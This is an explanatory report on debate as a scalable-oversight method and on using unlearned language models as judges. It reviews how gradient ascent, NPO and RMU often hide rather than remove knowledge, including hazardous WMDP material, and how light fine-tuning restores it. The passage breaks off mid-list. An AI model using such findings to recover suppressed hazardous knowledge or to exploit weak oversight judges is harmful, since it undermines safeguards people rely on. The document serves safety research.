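# Residual knowledge in unlearned models used as judges in debate experiments

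## Why debate experiments need a judge that does not know the answer

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor could not answer alone. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth, and a judge who knows little can still pick the right answer. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the field that studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

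In a debate experiment, the experimenters must know the right answer so that they can mark the judge's verdict, and the debaters should know it too. The judge must not know it, because the judge represents a human overseer facing a system that knows more. It is easy to find people who lack a given piece of knowledge, but much harder to find language models that lack it, because their training text covers so much of what has been published. One way around this would be to train the relevant knowledge out of a capable model, which is called unlearning.

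### One question, three protocols

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ask judges to choose between two statements about United States policy on commercial supersonic flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that the country banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and then dropped it as unviable.

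In the closed-book condition, the judge sees only the question and the two statements. Someone who knows no aviation history will guess, and will score about 50% over many such questions.

In consultancy, a single model argues for one of the statements and the judge may question it. The experimenters assign it the true statement in half of the runs and the false one in the rest, without telling the judge which. A consultant defending the research story has an incentive to leave out Concorde, and there is no opponent to bring it up. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this baseline as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, in which the rater hears from one persuasive system that may be wrong.

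In debate, each debater argues for one statement, and the judge chooses between the statements after three rounds. In the exchange about supersonic flight, one debater points out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976 and that American regulators had barred it from the lucrative routes across the country. The other insists that no reliable supersonic airliner existed, so there was nothing to ban.

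Debate experiments measure uplift, which is the judge's accuracy after the debate minus its closed-book accuracy, measured without the debate. Suppose a judge scores 50% closed-book and 75% after reading debates. The uplift is 25 points, so the debaters must have conveyed something useful. Now suppose the questions are about Concorde, and the judge remembers it well enough to score 95% both times. An experimenter who skipped the closed-book test would credit the debate with all 95%. Running the test would show no uplift, but the experimenter still could not tell whether the protocol had failed or had nothing to add because the judge already knew the answers.

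### Hiding the passage

Debate experiments usually keep the judge from knowing the answer by withholding a text. Michael and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations verified by software. Both debaters and judges were people, most of them members of New York University's debate team. General knowledge helps little with invented stories, and in 91% of the debates the judge began with odds between 45% and 55%. Judges reached 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy. In an average debate, they saw 3.5% of the story. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were no more accurate in debate (78%) than in consultancy (80%).

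Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then made the design work with models as debaters and with both models and people as judges. They ran the closed-book condition partly to check whether the stories were in the model judges' training data. Michael and colleagues had pointed out that the stories are in the public domain and that a model judge might draw on its memory of them.

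| Judge | Closed-book | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The model judge's closed-book accuracy was 48%, about what guessing would give, so the test found no sign that the judge already knew the answers. A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%. Khan and colleagues also report the share of the gap between these two scores that debate closed, calculated as accuracy after debate minus closed-book accuracy, divided by full-text accuracy minus closed-book accuracy. This comes to roughly 60%.

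Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the strong and weak parties in their experiment differ only in access to information. The judge is missing some pages, and a well-chosen quotation supplies them. When the researchers removed the quotation tool, accuracy fell because a debater on the wrong side could make up a version of the story that the judge could not check. The weakness of this design is that a layperson overseeing an expert system is usually in a worse position than someone who has not read a story. The layperson lacks the background needed to make sense of a quotation, and may not see which of two technical claims is even plausible.

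Some researchers have tried to create a gap in knowledge between the debaters and the judge. *nyu code debates update postmortem* describes experiments in which people who could not program judged debates about code. In *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, the debaters argued from invented descriptions. Neither design produces a model judge that lacks knowledge of a real subject.

### When nothing was hidden

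*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks of 128 questions each, but only three of the tasks came with an article that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater, and the four judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. On the three tasks with a hidden article, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with debate than when answering closed-book.

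On five further tasks, covering mathematics, logic, and general and scientific knowledge, the judge and debaters had the same material. Debate now helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037, where p is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large). For Gemini Pro 1.0 the difference was not significant, and Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse after a debate than with no help. On the ninth task, which combined text and images, the results for debate and closed-book answering did not differ significantly. Debate beat consultancy in every comparison, but Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy an easy baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

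This result has at least two possible explanations. The judges may already have known most of what the debaters could tell them. Or, as Kenton and colleagues suspect, developers may have tuned these models to answer questions directly, and judging a debate was an unfamiliar task. These explanations are hard to tell apart unless the experiment controls what the judge knows.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used newer models than that experiment and gives a more specific picture. It tested them on code and logic problems whose answers a program can check. One model proposed a solution, a critic attacked it, and a weaker judge decided. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones,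 and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' own summary, attributes the failures to judges that only summarised the critic or were already as good as the critic at spotting errors.

Model judges are now used in training as well as evaluation. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a model's verdicts on debates as the training reward. This recovered about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training with a model judge without debate and training on the true answers. If such judges are to supply training signals, it matters whether experiments measure how much the judges rely on the debaters or what they already know.

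### Judges who know, and judges told to believe otherwise

The experiments of Carro and colleagues, published in October 2026, show how far the problem has grown. They wrote 100 pairs of statements by hand, ten on each of ten scientific and technical topics that few laypeople follow, such as mirror-image molecules, exascale computers and supersonic aircraft. No domain expert checked the statements. They also paired each topic with a true and a false general belief. For aircraft, the false belief is that nobody has built a reliable supersonic plane, and a person who holds it will tend to choose the false statement in the pair about American policy. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters.

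The human part of the study covers 507 decisions across five experiments, with roughly equal numbers of true and false general beliefs. The main result comes from 92 people who each read one debate and then answered the question it addressed. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). About 21% of them switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4% switched from right to wrong. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Pooling the votes of three debate readers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

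A score of 57.6% is not far above guessing, and a two-proportion test comparing the final scores of the debate and consultancy groups gives p ≈ 0.24. The evidence for debate is that scores rose on average within the group that read debates, whose members had room to learn.

Most of the language models had far less room to improve. The table gives their accuracy before and after a debate, first for the unmodified models and then with a false general belief written into their instructions.

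| Judge | No planted belief: before | After | Planted false belief: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 25.2% | 32.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | 11.3% | 17.5% |
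| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 44.7% | 13.5% |

The five commercial models scored about 85% or more before the debate, even though the researchers had picked the topics for their obscurity. Only GPT-5.2 gained significantly from the debate. The three small open models knew less but still scored well above chance. They were also poor judges, strongly favouring whichever argument came first. Llama scored 83.3% when the correct side opened and 42.4% when it came second. Choosing a weaker model for its ignorance is therefore not much of a solution, because it still knows a fair amount and lacks some of the ability to weigh arguments that a judge needs.

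Carro and colleagues planted beliefs to get around the high starting scores. They told the judge that it held a certain general belief and should answer from that point of view. Before the verdict, they also told it to set aside its general knowledge and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Accuracy before the debate fell to 3.5%, far below the 50% expected of a judge that does not know the answer, which means the judge was either misinformed or acting as if it were.

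Averaging scores across judges with true and false planted beliefs can hide the effect of those beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 52.3% before the debate and 50.8% after it, as if it did not know the answer and the debate had not helped. But its score rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the planted belief was true, and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. With a false belief planted, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose somewhat after the debate, while GPT-5.2's fell by more than half.

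It is hard to say what such movements measure, because the model retains its knowledge of Concorde throughout. When a judge abandons the planted belief, the debaters may have persuaded it, or it may have stopped playing the role. Carro and colleagues concede that the instructions conflict and that some of the effect may depend on how each model resolves the conflict. They also held the open models' internal activity close to the pattern of a persona likely to have the false belief. On its own, this barely instilled the false belief in Llama and Qwen, which still chose the correct statement 65.7% and 63.1% of the time. In Gemma, it also lowered the scores of judges that were supposed to hold the true belief.

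They explain the contrast with Khan and colleagues by suggesting that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds. That seems plausible, and testing it on real subjects requires a model judge that lacks the relevant knowledge instead of pretending to lack it.

### Unlearning as a way to make the gap

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose a chosen body of knowledge and keep the rest. The material it should lose is called the forget set, and the material it should keep is called the retain set. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) includes a harmless example, the Harry Potter novels. A model that had truly unlearned them could no longer name the hero's school, but would write and reason as well as before. Training objectives vary by method, but tests usually measure both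 forgetting and retention. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), for example, accuracy should fall on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects and hold up on a broad test of general knowledge.

For the question about supersonic flight, the forget set would cover the history of supersonic aviation. The retain set would cover everything else, including what a reader needs to infer that a ban on passenger flights makes little sense unless someone was about to start them. If the training worked, a strong model's closed-book accuracy would drop to about 50%, but it would still be good at weighing arguments. Unlearning would remove knowledge of a whole subject, whereas hiding a passage withholds only one document, and the judge would not have to be told to ignore what it knows.

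Using an unlearned model as the judge works only if the knowledge has left the model, rather than just stopped showing up in its answers. If a debater's mention of Concorde were enough to bring the knowledge back, some of the measured uplift would come from the judge's own memory. Searches in December 2026 found no published debate experiment with an unlearned judge, so any estimate of the size of this effect is an inference from separate research on debate and on unlearning.

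## How unlearning methods suppress a domain

The usual evidence that an unlearned model lacks an answer is a low score on questions about the subject. But the main unlearning methods can all produce a low score while leaving the information in the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. The explanation below first defines removal, then covers what each method's training objective rewards.

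### Removed or hidden

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that "unlearning" can mean either removing information from the weights or making it harder to access. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948, the correct answer, or 1949. In an imaginary second world, the WHO was founded in 1949 and every book and web page gives that date. A developer in each world trains a model and then unlearns the founding date. If the unlearning has removed the date, the two models' weights will still differ because training is partly random, but nobody could tell from the weights which world a model came from.

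In symbols, removal means

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Y is the answer, treated as a random variable because it could have been either year. θ is the weights after the original training, U is the unlearning process, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. When the two years are equally likely, it ranges from 0 bits, if the weights contain no information about the answer, to 1 bit, if they fully determine it. If the value is above zero, the unlearning has hidden at least some of the information instead of removing it.

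This definition suits only questions that nobody could answer from general knowledge. A person who has never read about the WHO can rule out a founding date a million years ago, but cannot choose between 1948 and 1949. The question about supersonic flight fits the definition less well, because a judge can reason part of the way to the answer from knowledge that unlearning is supposed to leave intact. A judge that scores 60% on questions like this may still have lost everything in the forget set.

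Nobody can directly calculate how much information about a domain remains in a model with billions of weights, so researchers try to recover the information instead. If they succeed, the model still contained it, unless the test itself taught the model the answer. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests introduce substantial new information. A failed attempt is less conclusive, since a better method might have worked.

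Another standard is a model trained from scratch without the forget set, so it never had the information. Retraining a large model costs too much to be practical, so developers adjust the finished model instead. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, reserve the term "true forgetting" for methods that match the retrained model. They rank methods that weaken the internal representation of the knowledge second, and methods that only suppress the behaviour third. None of the methods in their survey, which runs to mid-2026, achieves true forgetting.

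### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives p, the probability of the whole passage. The loss on the passage is −log p, which is small when the model predicts the text well. Ordinary training changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. Gradient ascent reverses the direction and raises the loss on the forget set, which is the same as minimising

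gradient ascent loss = average of log p over the forget set

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) reason in *Negative Preference Optimization* that training on passages from a domain pushed the weights one way, so pushing them the other way should roughly undo it. Shankar and colleagues disagree, arguing that gradient ascent starts from the finished model and moves the weights along a new path, which leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

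The objective rewards only a low probability for the sentences in the forget set. Suppose a model gives "1948" a probability of 0.8 after the words "The WHO was founded in". Training could lower that probability, and reach the same loss, either by erasing the link between the organisation and the year or by keeping the link and changing a later stage of processing so that the model no longer outputs the year.

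Deeb and Roger built a model in which unlearning could only suppress knowledge, not remove it. Language models process text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. The researchers taught a model the randomly generated birthdays of invented people, adjusting only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then froze those layers, leaving what they had learned intact, and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, against 25% for guessing among four options, while accuracy on the others was 82%. Light retraining raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%.

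Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. The logarithm of p falls without limit as p approaches zero, and each halving of p lowers the loss by the same 0.69, whether p drops from 0.8 to 0.4 or from one in a million to one in two million. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of sentences that the model would already never produce. Zhang and colleagues found that this soon ruins the model's general ability, which they call catastrophic collapse.

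Gradient difference adds a counterweight:

gradient difference loss = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

The coefficient α sets the weight of the retain set, and with α = 0 the method is plain gradient ascent. With the retain term, the objective rewards a model that predicts the forget set badly and other text well. That discourages general damage, but the first term still depends only on the probability the model assigns to the forget set's sentences. Retraining often restored the knowledge even when Deeb and Roger had left the retain term out, which is evidence against the idea that this term protects the hidden information by penalising large changes.

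### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to avoid the collapse. They adapted it from preference optimization, in which a model trains on pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. A forget set supplies only answers to avoid, so NPO drops the better half of each pair. For a single passage, the loss is

NPO loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

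Here p is the passage's probability under the model being trained, and p₀ is its probability under the original model. β is a positive number that controls how quickly the pressure fades as p falls. Training minimises the average of this loss over the forget set.

At the start p equals p₀, so with β = 1 the loss is 2 log 2, or about 1.39. Once p has dropped to a tenth of p₀, the loss is about 0.19, and it can never go below zero. The effect on training is easiest to see from the size of the steps. An NPO step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by the weight

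2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

With β = 1, this weight is 1 at the start, 0.18 when p is a tenth of p₀ and 0.002 when it is a thousandth. Passages that the model has become unlikely to produce therefore have almost no effect on training. Zhang and colleagues prove that a simple classifier's parameters move away from their starting values in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

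Negative preference optimization (NPO) was tested on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. When Llama 2 7B had to forget a tenth of the authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method tested that passed the benchmark's test of forgetting while preserving most of the model's general ability. That test compares the unlearned model's outputs with those of a model that never saw the forgotten biographies, and it found no significant difference for NPO. The comparison is demanding, but it covers only outputs, and two models can respond alike to a set of questions and still differ in what their weights contain.

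NPO is stable because its updates become very small early in training, but this also limits how much it can erase. Once a sentence is a thousand times less likely than it was before unlearning, further training on it changes almost nothing else in the model, including other ways the model can produce the same fact.

### Where the lost probability goes

One TOFU question asks what language an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, usually writes in. The original model answers that she writes in English to reach a global audience. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used NPO to unlearn this answer. The unlearned model still replied that she mainly writes in English, although the unlearning had worked by two metrics. The probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and a measure of word overlap with it fell from 1.00 to 0.20.

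Training a model to suppress a reply can cause a squeezing effect. The model's probabilities for all possible replies must add up to 1, so lowering one raises others. Most of the gain goes to replies that were already likely, and these tend to be paraphrases of the one that training pushed down.

The made-up figures in the table illustrate how large the effect can be for the WHO question. They are based on the assumption that training lowers the probability of one exact sentence without changing the relative probabilities of all other replies.

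| Reply | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence in the forget set, giving 1948 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Other wordings that give 1948 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Replies that give another year | 0.05 | 0.165 |
| Replies that give no year | 0.05 | 0.165 |

The exact sentence is now 70 times less likely, but the chance of getting the right year has fallen only from 0.90 to 0.67. Gradient ascent can favour paraphrases even more, because each step also raises the raw score of every other reply in proportion to its current probability. A likely paraphrase therefore gains more than an unlikely mistake.

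To check that the English-language case was typical, Li, Wang and colleagues collected many replies from the original model and sorted them by likelihood. A second language model rated how close each reply was in meaning to the answer that unlearning was meant to remove. The most likely replies were rated closest. Replies from the NPO model scored only slightly lower than these, and well above replies from a model retrained without the forget set. During training, the likely paraphrases at first became more probable under both gradient ascent and NPO. They stayed probable under NPO, but gradient ascent later made them improbable, along with much else.

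One remedy is to penalise the model's own most confident replies as well as the sentences in the forget set. On the biology questions of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, one version reduced accuracy to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, was 54%, compared with 58% for the original model and 44% after NPO. This approach suppresses more wordings than NPO and does less damage to general knowledge, but its objective still acts on the model's outputs.

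A debate judge will rarely see questions worded exactly as in the forget set, so it matters how far suppression extends beyond that wording. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) unlearned facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster from Llama 3.2 3B. After NPO, the share of facts the model revealed when asked directly fell from 92% to 16%. But when the question stated the fact and asked which event it belonged to, the model still answered correctly for 92% of the facts.

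Part of that gap is unsurprising, because a person can know which shuttle broke apart after liftoff without knowing that it happened at 73 seconds. But when Peleg and colleagues used a richer training set that included reversed questions, success on those questions fell to zero. The first round of unlearning had evidently barely affected answers to reversed questions, even though it suppressed answers to the original form.

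### Scrambling the activations

The methods so far act on the model's output probabilities. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts earlier, on activations, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) draws the same contrast. RMU grew out of work by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Their early version pushed the activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's lack of knowledge, whereas RMU uses a random direction.

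Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give the loss as

RMU loss = average of ‖h(F) − c·u‖² + α × average of ‖h(R) − h₀(R)‖²

F is a passage from the forget set, and R is a passage from the retain set. h(F) and h(R) are the activations these passages produce at one chosen layer of the model being trained, averaged over tokens, and h₀(R) is the corresponding average for R in the original model. The vector u is a random unit vector, fixed before training. The constant c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets the weight given to the retain set. The notation ‖·‖² means squared distance.

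The first term is smallest when every forget passage produces the same activations, c·u. The activations for a question about the WHO's founding would then carry no information about the WHO into the later layers. The second term keeps activations on other text where they were. Dang and colleagues show mathematically that this kind of steering makes the model's scores for the next token more random and lowers its confidence, so that it gives wrong or meaningless answers. In Zephyr 7B, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 28.8% on the WMDP biology questions and from 43.5% to 28.8% on the cybersecurity questions. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%.

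How well RMU works depends on the layer it is applied to. With a fixed c, it worked when Dang and colleagues applied it to the third to tenth layers but largely failed in later layers, where activations on forget text are already larger than c and training did not bring them to the target. Their adaptive version, which scales the target to the size of the activations, works at most layers and reduced biology accuracy to 23.7%.

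Scrambled activations can produce chance-level answers while most of the model stays unchanged. Dang and colleagues updated only the chosen layer and the two before it, so every other layer kept its original weights and any information about the subject they held. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a short research note, examined a Zephyr model after RMU and found that its activations stayed close to the original model's until the target layer, where they suddenly grew much larger. The note describes RMU as flooding the model with a large meaningless signal whenever the text resembles the forget set. It attributes a significant part of the lost accuracy to that signal and the rest to an unidentified deeper change.

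If a signal of this kind is mainly responsible for the suppression, questions that don't trigger it should still get good answers. The Challenger experiment fits that prediction. After RMU, the model revealed only 4% of the facts when asked directly but succeeded on all the reversed questions. With the richer training set, which helped every other method, RMU's figure for reversed questions was still 96%.

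*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing a single component of Gemma 3's activations associated with French stopped the model from writing French, but the model still understood it. The experiment used a different technique from RMU and targeted a language instead of a body of facts. It is still relevant to debate because a judge mostly reads, and a judge that can no longer state a fact might still recognise it in a debater's argument.

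### Scores below chance

Benchmarks usually count lower accuracy on the forget set as better unlearning. This makes sense only until accuracy falls to chance. If a judge is right on 30% of two-option questions, anyone who always picks the option it rejects will be right on 70%, so its answers contain as much information as those of a judge that scores 70%.

The definition of removal can be used to calculate how much information a judge's answers carry about which option is correct. If both options are equally likely to be correct, and the judge errs equally often whichever one it is, an accuracy of 30% or 70% corresponds to about 0.12 bits per question, and an accuracy of 5% or 95% to about 0.71 bits. The answers carry no information only at 50%. Because the answers come from the weights, the weights must hold at least as much information as the answers do.

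Gradient ascent can push a judge below chance because the forget set is, in effect, a list of right answers. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.80 for 1948, the year the WHO was founded, and 0.05 for 1949. An ignorant model would rate the two years about equally, but training keeps pushing 1948 down past that point, and a judge choosing between the two years will then pick 1949 every time. If the WHO had been founded in 1949, the same training would have pushed 1949 down instead, so the finished weights depend on the right answer, which the definition of removal rules out.

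Training on false statements has the same flaw, and there it is easier to see. Deeb and Roger tested a method that trains the model on the incorrect options for each question. When a question has only two options, the incorrect one identifies the correct one. A model that learned the false statements perfectly would score 0% on such questions but still contain the full bit of information about each correct answer.

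RMU is less likely to produce reversed answers. Its target is a random direction unrelated to which option is right, so accuracy should be near chance. The 23.7% that Dang and colleagues report is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but the difference is within sampling error.

A judge can score below 50% without having hidden knowledge, either through bad luck or because the questions are misleading. A judge that guesses will get six or fewer out of 20 questions right about 6% of the time, but the same 30% score on 200 questions would be very hard to put down to luck. A judge with no knowledge of the subject will also do worse than chance if the false options sound more plausible than the true ones. Dates such as 1948 and 1949 help avoid this problem because neither sounds more likely.

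A judge that scores exactly 50% may still know some of the domain. Squeezing can leave some answers intact while gradient ascent reverses others, and a judge that consistently gets the same half of the questions right and the rest wrong will average 50%. Claude Sonnet 4's average under planted beliefs arose in a similar way in experiments by Carro and colleagues.

An average can also hide differences between types of question. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied NPO to Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy fell by 72% relative to the original model on questions that asked for a single fact, but by only 27% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a consequence that did not hold.

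## Knowledge that returns after light fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. A small amount of fine-tuning sometimes restores answers that unlearning had suppressed. If the new examples did not contain those answers, the answers must still have been in the model's weights. Researchers call this relearning, and tests of this kind provide most of the evidence that unlearned models retain knowledge they seem to have lost. These tests can mislead, because fine-tuning can also teach a model the answers.

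### Facts that cannot teach one another

In early relearning tests, researchers fine-tuned the unlearned model on some of the forget set and counted the steps or examples it took for the knowledge to return. Deeb and Roger argue that nobody knows how many steps would distinguish recovering hidden knowledge from learning it afresh. They also argue that if the facts in the forget set overlap, the training examples may reveal the test answers.

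Deeb and Roger use facts that share almost no information. For example, telling someone that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help them work out that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975, if they have forgotten both dates. Deeb and Roger make a model unlearn a collection of such facts, which they split at random into T for training and V for validation. They then fine-tune the unlearned model on T and test it on V, a procedure they call retraining on T.

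Unlearning acted on both T and V. If it gave the model a general tendency to get dates wrong, training on the dates in T should weaken that tendency for V too. If it removed the dates, accuracy on V should stay near chance however long the training continues, because neither the weights nor T would contain information about V.

Deeb and Roger used four datasets, three of which cover things the model learned in its original training.

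| Dataset | Content | How the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the twentieth century and their dates | Original training |
| MMLU | General-knowledge questions in ten subject categories with little overlap | Original training |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 questions on hazardous subjects, left after strict filtering of 3,260 for overlap | Original training |
| Random Birthdays | Randomly generated names and birth years | Fine-tuning by the researchers |

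The main experiments used Llama 3 8B. Each dataset had five parts of 157 questions, four of them for T (628 questions) and one for V. The researchers unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested the model on multiple-choice questions, since a model that has lost a fact should have lost it in every format. They compared gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect options, each at a strength that lowered accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. The measure of success for the retraining was

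recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

Both models get the same practice at multiple-choice questions, so the practice alone cannot produce a high recovery rate. On the three datasets of pretrained knowledge, the rate was at least 88% for every method. This slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because it includes lucky guesses. For example, if the original model scores 80% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 70%. A model that had lost all the knowledge and guessed would still score 25%, a recovery rate of 31%. Counting only accuracy above chance, the recovered share in this example is about 83%.

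Stronger unlearning did little to stop knowledge from returning. When Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the Years dataset until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still recovered many of the dates. Retraining was similarly effective on the RMU version of Zephyr 7B released by the method's developers, and on a model that other researchers had altered to resist fine-tuning.

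Two checks make the test more convincing. The first used the model described earlier, whose frozen layers were known to contain the birthdays. Retraining brought most of them back, so the test can find hidden knowledge. The second used a model that had never seen the random birthdays. After training it on T, the best score the researchers could get on V was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so training on some birthdays evidently teaches very little about the others.

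On Random Birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on incorrect options were below 35%. Since the original model cannot score more than 100%, accuracy on V was also below 35% for these two methods, and the models had not recovered most of the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts in a superficial way that later training can easily undo. They tested only one dataset of this kind, but the result suggests that benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them, may make an unlearning method look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from the original training. A debate judge's knowledge of a real subject comes from the original training, so the 88% figure is more relevant.

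An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite result for the birthdays, that retraining recovered the unlearned information. That version's dataset accidentally included a few names more than once, with different birth years. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for the same two methods. It is not obvious why a few repeated names mattered so much, but the episode shows that a small overlap between facts can easily change the conclusion.

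Requiring independent facts also limits what the test can cover. Deeb and Roger say that it would be hard to apply to a skill such as programming, where learning one part helps with the rest. An experimenter who used unlearning to remove programming skill from a judge of debates about code could not use this test to check whether the skill was gone. The test can also miss remaining knowledge, because fine-tuning on T might not improve accuracy on V if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network.

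### Restoring a name without mentioning it

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on text that was less closely related to the test questions. In one experiment, they trained Llama 2 7B on the Harry Potter novels and related material, then applied unlearning to remove that knowledge. They fine-tuned the resulting model on passages from the books, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" before fine-tuning and "Hermione Granger" afterwards.

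A similar test on TOFU's invented authors used fine-tuning questions that mentioned one of an author's books and asked for the title of another. In both experiments, more than 70% of attempts recovered the missing name or title when the unlearning had been brief. Longer unlearning made recovery harder, as did too much fine-tuning in the TOFU experiment.

To find out why this works, they built a simpler case. They trained a model to memorise long strings of common first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then made it unlearn the strings until it never produced the pair. Then they fine-tuned it on the same strings, cut off at "Anthony", so that "Mark" never followed. The table shows how often the model still continued "Anthony" with "Mark", depending on how many times the pair had occurred in the original strings.

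| Length of fine-tuning | Pair occurred once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| Medium | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| Longer | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Hu and colleagues explain that unlearning lowers the probability of each word in a passage but leaves the associations between words in place. When fine-tuning makes "Anthony" likely again, the associated word "Mark" also becomes likely again. Recovery is easier when the original association was stronger.

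Fine-tuning on English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time. A list of women's names restored it 20% of the time, and gibberish or Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored it 9% of the time. Hu and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning restores more when its text is more closely related to what the model has unlearned. BLUR, a later benchmark from the same group, sorted fine-tuning texts by topic and found that those closest to the forgotten subject restored the most.

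Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, dispute that explanation. BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so larger sets got more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so measuring it at one fixed point could favour one set by accident. When they gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best result, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, filler text in the style of "Lorem ipsum" did about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

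They propose that sentence form matters more than subject. To test this, they had Llama 2 7B unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors and asked it for their full names. One question gives a birthplace, Kuwait City, and a date, and the answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. They compared two sets of fine-tuning examples:

- On-topic questions concerned the same ten authors but did not ask for their names. One asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.
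- Same-form questions asked for full names in nearly the same words, but for other authors, whom the model had not unlearned. One answer is Hsiao Yun-Hwa.

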